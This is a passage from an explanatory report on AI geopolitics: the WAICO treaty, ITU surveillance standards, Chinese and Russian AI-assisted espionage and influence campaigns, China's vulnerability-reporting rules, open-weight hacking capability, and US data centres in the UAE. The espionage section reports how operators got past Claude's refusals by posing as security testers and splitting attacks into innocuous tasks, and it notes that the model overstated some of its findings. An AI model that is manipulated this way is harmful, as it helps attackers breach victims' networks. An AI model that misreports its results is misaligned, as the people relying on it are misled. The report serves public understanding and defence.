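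WAICO has a Council, in which every member sits, and a Secretariat. The Council decides by consensus if it can. Otherwise it needs a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, at a meeting that at least two-thirds of all members attend. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision with 29 members, and a single vote with three, but 13 out of 20 and 1 out of 2 both fall short of two-thirds. The correct figures, if everyone present votes, are:

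| Members | Smallest valid meeting | Votes needed at that meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

China therefore has no formal veto. If 38 members all voted, it would need 12 others to help block a decision. Its influence is more likely to come from hosting the organisation and supplying much of the technology that members want.

Money could be another source of influence. Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, but WAICO may also accept money from companies and individuals. The Council must approve each of these outside contributions, which must not distort the organisation's aims. A Chinese camera maker could therefore help fund a body that coordinates standards for its customers, if enough of those customers' governments agreed.

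Magliveras thinks WAICO might eventually produce binding rules, which the UN would find hard to ignore. But its functions in the treaty don't include inspecting laboratories or punishing members. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law website, proposes giving WAICO a monitoring role and the authority to harmonise safety standards. The founders chose a much weaker body, which any member can leave with a year's notice.

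The treaty takes effect once three states have ratified it. China's legislature did so on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported, and the Russian state agency Sputnik reported that Russia's government published its acceptance on 18 November. China and Russia account for two of the three. The Russian business site Klerk.ru says the treaty takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's own decree, so the site may have confused the treaty with the decree.

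### The founders and their reasons

The full list of founders appears in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, and its regional totals match those in AsiaOne's report. Sorted by Freedom House's 2025 ratings, the founders are:

| Rating | Founders |
|---|---|
| Free (3) | Brazil, Senegal, South Africa |
| Partly Free (8) | Indonesia, Kenya, Lesotho, Malaysia, Mozambique, Pakistan, Serbia, Zambia |
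| Not Free (18) | Algeria, Belarus, Cambodia, Cameroon, China, Congo, Cuba, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Oman, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Venezuela |

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Freedom House rated five of them Not Free (Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania and Vietnam), Georgia and Togo Partly Free, and Dominica Free. By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, Yicai reported.

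Autocracies are therefore a majority of the signatories, but Brazil and South Africa hold competitive elections and have courts that rule against their governments. Both had practical reasons to sign. Membership costs them little, doesn't require them to change their laws, and gives them a vote on any standards the organisation recommends. The United States had also imposed heavy tariffs on Brazil in 2025 and boycotted the G20 summit that South Africa hosted that November, so neither country had much reason to leave AI rules to the Americans. Both belong to BRICS, the group of emerging economies that issued its own statement on AI governance in 2025, and Magliveras mentions a suggestion that WAICO is an offshoot of it.

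India also belongs to BRICS, but it did not join the organization. Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* presents this as a strategic choice. India has a disputed border with China and hosted its own global AI summit in February 2026. Its absence weakens China's claim to have brought together the Global South, a loose term for the world's poorer and formerly colonised countries.

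Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, gave the strongest public support, predicting in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping AI. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, puts more emphasis on compatible systems and on rules that account for countries still building their digital capacity.

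### How norms travel

A government can spread its view of acceptable AI through the default settings of exported products and through training courses for foreign officials, without persuading anyone of a political theory. Freedom House reported in 2018 that Chinese officials had held sessions on managing media and information for officials from 36 of the 65 countries it studied. Vietnamese officials attended one in April 2017, and the next year Vietnam passed a cybersecurity law that closely resembled China's. The course may have provided a model, but Vietnam's one-party government probably wanted such a law already.

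Diplomats also compete over wording in UN documents because later documents tend to repeat language that governments have already accepted. CEIAS notes that in the week of WAICO's launch, China presented a paper at the UN promoting "cyber sovereignty", the idea that each state should control the internet and digital technology within its borders. China also prefers UN processes limited to governments over those that include companies and civic groups. CEIAS argues that in practice this means deferring to state control of information.

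Some of this wording is already spreading between organisations. Article 3 of WAICO's treaty calls for coordinating development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* quotes almost the same phrase from that organisation, a security and economic grouping that includes China and Russia. In that version, the phrase follows the words "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty". A government can cite this sovereignty wording when foreigners criticise how it uses AI on its own citizens, though the wording doesn't authorise any particular abuse.

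### A facial recognition standard at the ITU

Technical standards can affect what a camera does, though they are less visible than UN resolutions. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, sets standards for communications equipment. In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported, from leaked documents, that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the Chinese companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and other surveillance.

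An ITU standard starts as a paper that a company or government submits to one of the ITU's study groups. Engineers then revise the draft, usually over about two years. If the group treats the standard as purely technical, it can use a fast procedure. Members have four weeks to comment, and if nobody raises a substantive objection, the ITU adopts the standard. If the group decides the standard raises policy questions, it has to formally consult governments, which takes longer.

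The choice of procedure therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a draft requires every compliant system to be able to check faces against a watch list. Engineers would treat this as a technical specification, but it is also a policy that affects protesters. Few people at these meetings are there to point that out. Mehwish Ansari of Article 19, a free-expression group, told the *Financial Times* that the meetings included virtually no experts on human rights or data protection.

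An adopted standard is voluntary unless a government requires it. A city can copy it into a tender, which favours companies whose products already comply. World Trade Organization rules also require members, with some exceptions, to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. The *Financial Times* found that countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt ITU standards as policy, and that many of these countries lack the staff to write their own.

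It is much less clear how often an ITU standard has changed what a city bought. Sales of Chinese surveillance technology to less democratic governments rose after unrest, which suggests that standards influence what a system can do more than whether a government buys one. The standards may also just record what companies already make.

WAICO could strengthen China's position at this stage. If its 38 signatories agreed on a draft beforehand, about a fifth of the ITU's 194 member states would enter the discussion already supporting it. Other countries are organising too. The Korea Times (2026) reports that South Korea and four other mid-sized states plan to submit joint drafts to the main international AI standards committee, which ISO and IEC run jointly. The head of South Korea's standards agency presented the plan as a counterweight to the United States and China.

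### The Council of Europe convention and the Paris Call

Two other agreements show what WAICO's treaty leaves out. The first is the Framework Convention on AI (Council of Europe, 2024), which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the European Union. The second agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, followed on 9 November 2026. Its signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

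| | WAICO treaty | Council of Europe convention | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding once in force, but with few duties | Binding once in force | Political pledge |
| Main subject | Access, cooperation and common standards | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Testing and alerts about serious incidents |
| Use of AI by the state | Civilian uses only; no limits on police use among its purposes | Must respect rights; national security exempt | Not a main subject |
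| Notable absentees | United States, EU, India | China, Russia, India, Brazil | United States, China, Google, Meta |

The wording on rights differs greatly. The convention requires its parties to keep AI use by public authorities consistent with human rights, to offer remedies to people whose rights it violates, and to prevent AI from being used to undermine elections or the independence of courts. Human rights are not among WAICO's four stated purposes. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the organisation as following the purposes of the UN Charter, which include promoting human rights. But the Charter also bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's own jurisdiction, so it could be cited both to promote human rights and to oppose outside interference.

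The convention is weaker in practice than this comparison suggests. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security, though these must still respect international law. China describes its policing in Xinjiang as such an activity. The convention also lets each government decide how to regulate private companies. Magliveras notes that by August 2026 nobody had ratified it and fewer than half of the eligible states had signed. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) shows that the EU was preparing to join, but that proposal was more than a year old by then.

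The Paris Call is even weaker. According to The Next Web, it promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. It may help laboratories warn one another about a dangerous model, but it would not help people identified by surveillance cameras, such as protesters in Uganda.

A government can join both the Council of Europe convention and WAICO. Georgia signed the convention in 2024 and joined WAICO in 2026. Between those dates, its government was cracking down on protesters and independent media, which suggests that a signature is poor evidence of how a state will treat its citizens.

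### Spreading state control or answering exclusion

Critics see WAICO as a way to spread Chinese ideas about state power. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, sees it as part of a pattern in which China creates and leads international institutions. Xi wants AI to remain under human control. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that in China this effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the internet regulator. Almost anyone could support "human control", but if WAICO recommended it as a standard, a member could comply by giving its censors authority over every chatbot.

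A commentary from CGTN (2025), China's international state broadcaster, fits this reading. It placed non-interference at the core of the planned organisation's mission and included data sovereignty among its principles. But the commentary is a poor guide to the treaty, because it described a fund that would collect royalties on commercial AI revenue, and the treaty's funding clause, as Magliveras describes it, contains no such levy.

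The critics are probably right about what China would like WAICO to do, but it is harder to show that WAICO will change how its members govern. Belarus and Myanmar already repressed people without a treaty, and Uganda bought Huawei cameras without being a founding member. WAICO could have more effect in places such as Kenya or Zambia, where courts, journalists and opposition parties still argue over what the police may do. Officials there could cite an international standard to justify a system that their parliament had never debated.

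Supporters reply that these countries had no other body to join. Tsinghua CISS (2026), a security research centre in Beijing, says WAICO gives the Global South more representation in AI governance. The UN's advisory body on AI supports the complaint about exclusion. In 2024 it examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries took part in none of them, while seven rich democracies took part in all. No African government helped negotiate the Council of Europe convention. A state outside the Council of Europe that didn't help negotiate the convention can join only after it has entered into force, and only if invited with the consent of every party. WAICO is open to any state that its own Council approves.

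The UN offers a more neutral forum, and it held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. But the United States objected strongly in February when the General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended WAICO's signing and said the next day that every nation needs a seat at the table. His attendance and remark suggest that democracies would compete better by offering poorer countries a role than by telling them to refuse one from China, though they don't amount to an endorsement of China's views on policing.

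The case for WAICO as a channel on safety is that the last of its four purposes is to address AI's risks together, and that Chinese leaders show signs of taking those risks seriously. In November 2026, an essay on global AI governance in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, warned that frontier models were showing signs of escaping human constraints and that rapidly self-improving AI could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment judged this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

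Because officials look to *Qiushi* for what they may safely say and work on, the essay makes it harder to dismiss Chinese talk of AI risk as meant only for foreigners. But a party that fears losing control of AI has reason both to cooperate abroad and to tighten its hold on developers at home, so the essay is also compatible with Chatham House's reading of "human control".

WAICO is also not well suited to acting on such fears, because China is its only known signatory with developers near the frontier. The organisation could spread safety tests to countries that use Chinese models, which would be worthwhile because outside testers have found security flaws in some of those models. But an agreement to limit the most dangerous systems would need the United States, which has not joined.

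## AI in Chinese espionage and influence campaigns

Chinese groups have used AI to break into companies and government ministries and to pose as local people in online propaganda. In several of the best-documented cases, they used American AI. A government can use AI against another society in these ways without selling it anything or persuading it to adopt new rules.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

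In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. It traced the campaign over ten days, banning accounts and notifying victims as it went.

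Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the operators falsely claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences, and they divided each attack into small technical jobs that looked harmless on their own. People picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it, and choosing which data to steal. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human for two to ten minutes.

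Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, though this doesn't mean that it supplied most of the judgement. The group relied mainly on standard, freely available hacking tools. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. They got into a "handful" of their targets, which is roughly one in six if a handful means about five. The campaign was novel because a few people could attack many organisations at once.

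Outsiders can check very little of this account. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) notes that Anthropic did not disclose how it had identified the hackers. China's foreign ministry said the company had made its accusations without evidence, according to Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. Anthropic also named no victims and published no technical traces, such as server addresses, that other security companies could look for. It stands to benefit from the story commercially and politically, because it sells AI for cyber defence and campaigns for tighter controls on China.

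But the story also embarrasses Anthropic, whose safeguards failed, so the company probably did not invent the attack. Its description of how the hackers used Claude is more reliable than its attribution of the attack to the Chinese state, because Anthropic could see the hackers' requests directly but had to infer who sponsored them from evidence it has kept private.

America's lead in AI capability did not prevent this campaign, and it may have helped the hackers by giving them a better tool. But because Claude is a closed model, Anthropic could detect the campaign and cut it off. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no developer could have done either.

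### Students in Changsha and spies in Russia

Other groups have since adopted similar methods. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha, Hunan, and targeted about fifty organisations. Two were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. Their AI agents searched around the clock for unknown flaws in security products, and one search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Thirteen other agents collected public documents, some from American military websites.

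Anthropic calls this espionage and notes that the collection matched the priorities of state intelligence, but it does not say that the government directed the group. It also reports that the operators carried out hands-on intrusions only against victims inside China. That is hard to reconcile with its statement that they retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency, unless the AI agents did this unattended. The students could have been working for the state, a contractor or themselves.

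The most serious state espionage in the same report was Russian. Operators whom Anthropic links to Russian intelligence used Claude against Ukrainian and European government bodies, and their software rewrote itself whenever a security product recognised it. Russia's own AI developers are far from the frontier, so a state evidently doesn't need to lead in AI to spy with it, as long as its hackers can access someone else's model.

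Stricter safeguards on American models would make that access harder, but some users would switch to others. Anthropic has seen people it blocked move to open-source models, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). Mali's government, for example, ended up running its surveillance platform locally on other models.

### GoLaxy

In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former government technologist at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages of Chinese documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* recounts that Goldstein enlisted Brett Benson, a Mandarin-speaking political scientist at Vanderbilt who was at first very sceptical. They later released the papers as *The GoLaxy Documents* so that others could examine them.

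The documents describe a system that collects millions of social media posts, builds psychological profiles of the people who wrote them, and uses a language model to run fake accounts tailored to each person. Older propaganda accounts mostly repeated slogans, but these were supposed to hold conversations and adapt. The files included dossiers on about 2,000 American public figures, including at least 117 members of Congress.

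There is reasonable evidence that GoLaxy had government clients. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010, according to Defense One (2025), though nobody has publicly confirmed that the government controls it directly. When *The New York Times* asked GoLaxy for comment, the company began removing references to its national security work from its website. It denied building a bot network or doing any work related to elections in Hong Kong or elsewhere, according to *Times* reporting collected by the AI Incident Database.

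The evidence that the system worked is much weaker. Goldstein and Benson concluded that GoLaxy had run campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but they relied on the company's own papers. Schneier (2025), in *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies*, notes that firms in this business compete for government contracts and have to market their products. Such firms have a reason to exaggerate. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) cautiously describes GoLaxy as a firm that "claims to have worked" for Chinese intelligence and the military.

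Most of the papers are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. The Record identifies the language model behind the personas as DeepSeek, which released its first models in late 2023, so much of the dated material must describe an earlier system or a plan. The dossiers show that GoLaxy collected information about Americans, but not that it contacted them. None of these accounts gives a figure for how many people the personas reached or persuaded.

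### The audience for China-linked campaigns

OpenAI has better evidence about audiences, because it can compare what people asked ChatGPT to write with what later appeared online. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish progress reports on "cyber special operations", which were covert campaigns against critics of the Communist Party. The user mentioned 300 operators in one province and similar teams in others.

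In October 2025 the same user asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user returned with a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, apparently carried out without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI's investigators found the hashtag the report mentioned, along with matching cartoons and videos. Hardly anyone had seen them. The most popular cartoon they found on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views, and the YouTube videos had fewer than ten each.

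The user's own figures are nearly as poor. One unit had published more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them received more than 300 shares or comments:

150 ÷ 50,000 = 0.3%

Audience size is a bad measure of the operations against individuals, however. In 2023 operators spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for Jie Lijian, a living dissident, and *Voice of America* reported the rumours of his death at the time. The user also described operators who posed as American immigration officials and warned a dissident in the United States that their public statements had broken the law. OpenAI could not confirm that episode, or the claims that some targets had posted less or given up. If the claims about the targets are true, the operations silenced people without persuading a wider public. *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through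 one official’s use of ChatGPT* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes OpenAI's lead investigator, Ben Nimmo, calling this repression "industrialized".

Two more campaigns tried to influence American debates about technology. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts that posed as ordinary Americans and complained that AI data centres were raising electricity prices. Their operators probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. A second group made cartoons attacking American tariffs and asked ChatGPT to include Donald Trump but leave out Xi Jinping. OpenAI put this activity in the lowest of the six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Most posts got little or no response.

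China's embassy in Washington rejected what it called groundless attacks, according to HNGN's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to inflame U.S. tech debates, OpenAI says* (2026). OpenAI is spending billions of dollars on American data centres, as Clubic's *Des messages anti-IA générés avec ChatGPT* notes, so it benefits if people associate opposition to them with Chinese interference. OpenAI does describe the debate as legitimate, and Nimmo said the campaign had not created it. Still, publicity about a campaign that almost nobody saw could make it easier to dismiss real residents who worry about their electricity bills.

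Better models would probably not have won these campaigns a large audience. In a Russian operation described in OpenAI's February report, a single request to ChatGPT produced seven posts, and different accounts on X published six of them. One post, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, got over 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, got 57. Since the same model wrote both at the same time, the difference probably came from the accounts. Similarly, among the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report, none of which came from China, those with the widest genuine reach used state radio and television.

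This evidence is biased because AI companies can study only the campaigns they detect. They might miss a skilful campaign, or one that runs models on its own computers. The user in OpenAI's February report said that teams in their province had experimented with local copies of DeepSeek and Qwen. The known cases show that AI does not guarantee an audience, but they do not rule out that other Chinese campaigns have found one.

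### What a Chinese laboratory would have to report

A Chinese group was already able to spy with an American model, but building the best model first could give China a further advantage. According to Anthropic, the Communist Party would have had "first access" to a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview. China's 2021 Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities offer one legal route to some of that advantage.

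Article 7 requires companies to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them, the Atlantic Council explains. Reports must include the product's name, model and version, and the flaw's technical characteristics, scope and potential harm, according to the technology news site The Stack. Researchers may not publish the details before a fix is available. Duo's *How Security Flaws Became a National Resource in China* quotes researchers who found that the rules also give the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, access to flaws it would not otherwise have learned about.

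Suppose Moonshot had built such a model and the model had found a serious flaw in a foreign web browser. If the rules applied, Moonshot would have two days to send the ministry a description of the flaw. It would not have to hand over the model or a working attack, but a capable intelligence agency could often develop an attack from the description. The agency could then use the attack until the browser's maker released a fix and users installed it. The maker might also hear about the flaw quickly, because suppliers who find a flaw in a component must immediately notify whoever supplied it, according to the law firm Garrigues.

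It is uncertain whether the rules would apply. They clearly cover companies that find flaws in their own products. The Atlantic Council thinks they also seem to cover flaws in other companies' code. Regulators set a precedent in 2021 when they suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business because it had not reported a flaw in Log4j, a widely used free software package. But Ding, in ChinAI, cites a study that found the rules unclear about who counts as a provider and how serious a flaw must be to require reporting.

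According to the study, the ministry also probably could not cope with the volume of reports, and a Mythos-level model would make that problem much worse. The 129,000 vulnerabilities from Anthropic's pilot programme come to more than 1,000 a day. Although officials could not examine them all properly, spies would need only a few useful ones.

Experience with the rules so far is less alarming than their wording. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) looked for the rules' effect in records of who had disclosed flaws in a range of software. It found that national regulations affect the supply of research into software flaws, but less strongly and consistently than one might expect. These records can't show whether the government saw the flaws first, so they bear only on the worry that Chinese researchers would stop reporting flaws to foreign companies.

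Anthropic's claim is plausible even if the vulnerability rules turn out to be weak, because a laboratory could hardly refuse a request for the model itself under China's intelligence law. That general power matters more than the 48-hour rule, which would give officials a list of flaws but not the model that could find more.

### How long a head start lasts

The benefit of being first also depends on how soon others catch up. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

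The institute gave each model 70 separate tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had it attack simulated company networks. It looked for the earliest closed model with similar results. On the separate tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. On the network attacks, which require a long series of correct steps, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute has more confidence in the result for the separate tasks because it tested far fewer networks than tasks.

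Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, so this estimate would put an open-weight equivalent somewhere between August and November. The institute warns against that kind of projection, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances and the open models it tested had only matched earlier ones. Kimi K3, released in July, supports the warning. These are the average results that UK AISI and CAISI published, together with an American average on the first test from The Decoder:

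| Model | Score on writing attacks for known browser flaws | Steps completed in a 32-step network attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 17 |
| Best American models | 76% | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 improved on GLM-5.2 in about a month but remained much closer to it than to the American models. A head start at the level of Mythos may therefore last longer than seven months.

The practical gap between Kimi K3 and the American models is smaller for criminals and spies than the table shows. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Someone whom Anthropic would refuse can use Kimi K3's full abilities, which the testers judged to include attacking small, weakly defended company networks once inside them. The simulated network had no active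 defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

Even a lead of a few months could have lasting effects in espionage, which is the best argument that it matters who develops a better model first. Anthropic found signs that the 2025 hackers passed their access to victims' networks to other teams for longer operations. If a Chinese agency used a superior model to enter a power company's network in May, a defender who got an equally good model in November would still have to find the intruder.

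Ding is less worried, because defenders can use the same models. He notes that Mozilla's work with Mythos Preview was a wake-up call but also showed that many of the company's systems were already fairly well protected. But Mozilla makes a major browser and employs security specialists, so its experience may not apply to a town council with old software and nobody to update it.

Cheap models put local councils at risk of cyberattack whichever country leads in AI. The British institute estimates that a full attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but at that price an attacker willing to break into any council can try many.

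In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the United States develop capable open-weight models without dangerous hacking abilities and share the methods with China. If Chinese developers adopted the methods, their later models might be less useful to attackers. This would not affect the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded, so the council would still need to update its software.

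## American AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates

The United States is also placing some of its best computing in a friendly autocracy, the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The UAE is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies that bans political parties. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the two countries announced a 26-square-kilometre campus near Abu Dhabi with room for 5 gigawatts of AI data centres. Its first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, is mainly for OpenAI.

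### Owners and users

G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is paying for the campus and building it through its subsidiary Khazna. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan controls G42. He is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the company is closely tied to the state. Its partners in the first phase are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank.

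According to Chavez (2025) in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Emiratis provide land and money and run the buildings, while American firms provide and operate the models and cloud software. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as the user. Others may use the cluster too. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says it will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models.

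A preliminary agreement in 2025 reportedly allowed the UAE to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year, with 100,000 going to G42 and 400,000 to American firms operating in the country. The first approval came in November 2025, when the Commerce Department let G42 buy up to 35,000 GB300 chips, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026). A GB300 does about as much 8-bit arithmetic as 2.5 H100s, so the approval covered the equivalent of roughly 88,000 H100s, about a third of what Epoch expects in the first two buildings.

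### Construction by late 2026

On 18 November 2026 Epoch still listed the site's operating power as zero. It projected that two buildings with 200 megawatts and 253,000 H100-equivalents would open around 1 December, but its latest satellite image was a year old and showed both buildings only partly complete.

People involved in the project are more confident. The Emirati ambassador to Washington said in May that the first advanced AI chips had reached the country, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). In August a Khazna executive said that workers had enclosed both buildings and were installing equipment, and that customers would get the capacity this year (Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026)). But in late October The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest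 test yet* (2026) reported that the first phase's progress was unclear. An opening around the end of the year is plausible but unconfirmed. Epoch expects the full gigawatt, with about 2 million H100-equivalents, in January 2028; the other four gigawatts are still only planned.

### The July 2026 rule

Washington first tried to control G42's use of American technology through a contract. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a binding agreement that the American and Emirati governments had helped to negotiate. G42 promised to exclude Chinese customers, and Microsoft can take disputes to arbitration in London. The agreement appears to cover only systems that Microsoft runs. In October 2025 Chavez found no equivalent for Stargate UAE, but expected export licences to serve the same purpose by banning Chinese equipment and staff and requiring logs, audits and American inspections.

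In July 2026 BIS, the US export control agency, removed the need for many of those licences. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out the rule, which took effect on 10 July without public comment. It treats recipients in the UAE differently:

| Recipient | Advanced AI chips | Licence exception for other sensitive goods |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | Yes |
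| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No licence needed | Yes |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | Licence needed, with a promise of favourable review | No |
| Other companies | Licence needed | No |

The exception in the last column covers some military and space goods, under certain conditions. Anthropic is not on the list of approved American companies.

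BIS writes that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to keep their status. Export control experts told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such a clause and didn't know how G42 could satisfy it. G42 might have to register in an American state, sell a majority stake, or put sensitive operations under a separate American board. It has held exploratory talks about a majority sale. But the clause appears only in BIS's explanation of the rule. The regulation itself contains nothing about nationality, and the approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice. Washington could therefore renew the approval without a takeover, or use the deadline to demand something else.

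American ownership would also damage G42's business. G42 sells "sovereign AI", promising governments in the Middle East and Africa that they will keep legal control of what they run on its computers. Under American ownership, G42 would have to give American police any data they had a warrant for, wherever it was stored.

The rule also limits BIS's power to impose conditions. BIS can require inspections and logging as conditions of a licence, but not for a shipment that needs no licence. The published rule sets no such requirements for G42's chips, though private contracts or unpublished terms between the governments may. BIS's restrictions on particular end uses and end users still apply. The November rule on remote access would apparently require a licence for chips going to an Emirati data centre that rented significant compute to Chinese companies.

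### What inspectors can check

BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, and chips are the easiest thing for that officer to check. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72, so 100,000 chips would fill about 1,400 racks, which a small team could count and compare with delivery records. If nobody counts them, diversion may be discovered only later and indirectly. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with large-scale smuggling.

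Satellite images make it possible to check on data centres without the host country's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes them as independent evidence about data centres that companies may not disclose. The images can show buildings and cooling equipment but not who is using the chips.

Inspections protect well against theft of the hardware but poorly against misuse of the chips or copying of a model's weights. A Chinese laboratory could rent servers through a company registered in a third country, and an inspector walking past the racks would notice nothing unusual. Logs would show how much computing each account had used, but the operator keeps the logs, and the name on the account might be false. A thief could copy a model's weights without removing any chips.

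### Suppliers, electricity and money

Supporters of the campus point out that the UAE was going to build AI data centres anyway. Chavez writes that the Gulf deals align the region's digital infrastructure with American rather than Chinese technology. Reuters reports that, in return for chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres. G42 had already removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies, and these actions are better evidence of a change than the UAE's promises.

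The ambassador says the UAE is "not hedging", but the Emirati model K2 Think is built on Alibaba's Qwen, which suggests that the break with China doesn't extend to free Chinese model weights. Huawei could not have supplied a campus of this size, since its Horinger site has less than a third of the computing power that Epoch expects in the first two Abu Dhabi buildings. Keeping Huawei out matters more for networks and cloud services, which it can supply now, and for later years if its chip production grows.

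Electricity is a stronger argument for building in the UAE. In the United States, projects with a combined capacity of about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting for grid connections, and a new AI campus can wait years for one. Emirati state companies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together. The UAE still has to build most of the supply, because the full campus would use a quarter as much electricity as the whole country did in 2025. One project, due in 2027, combines 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with batteries to deliver a steady 1 gigawatt. A new gas plant will supply another gigawatt to data centres.

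The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that funds in the region are discussing taking part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

### Amodei's memo and Gulf investors

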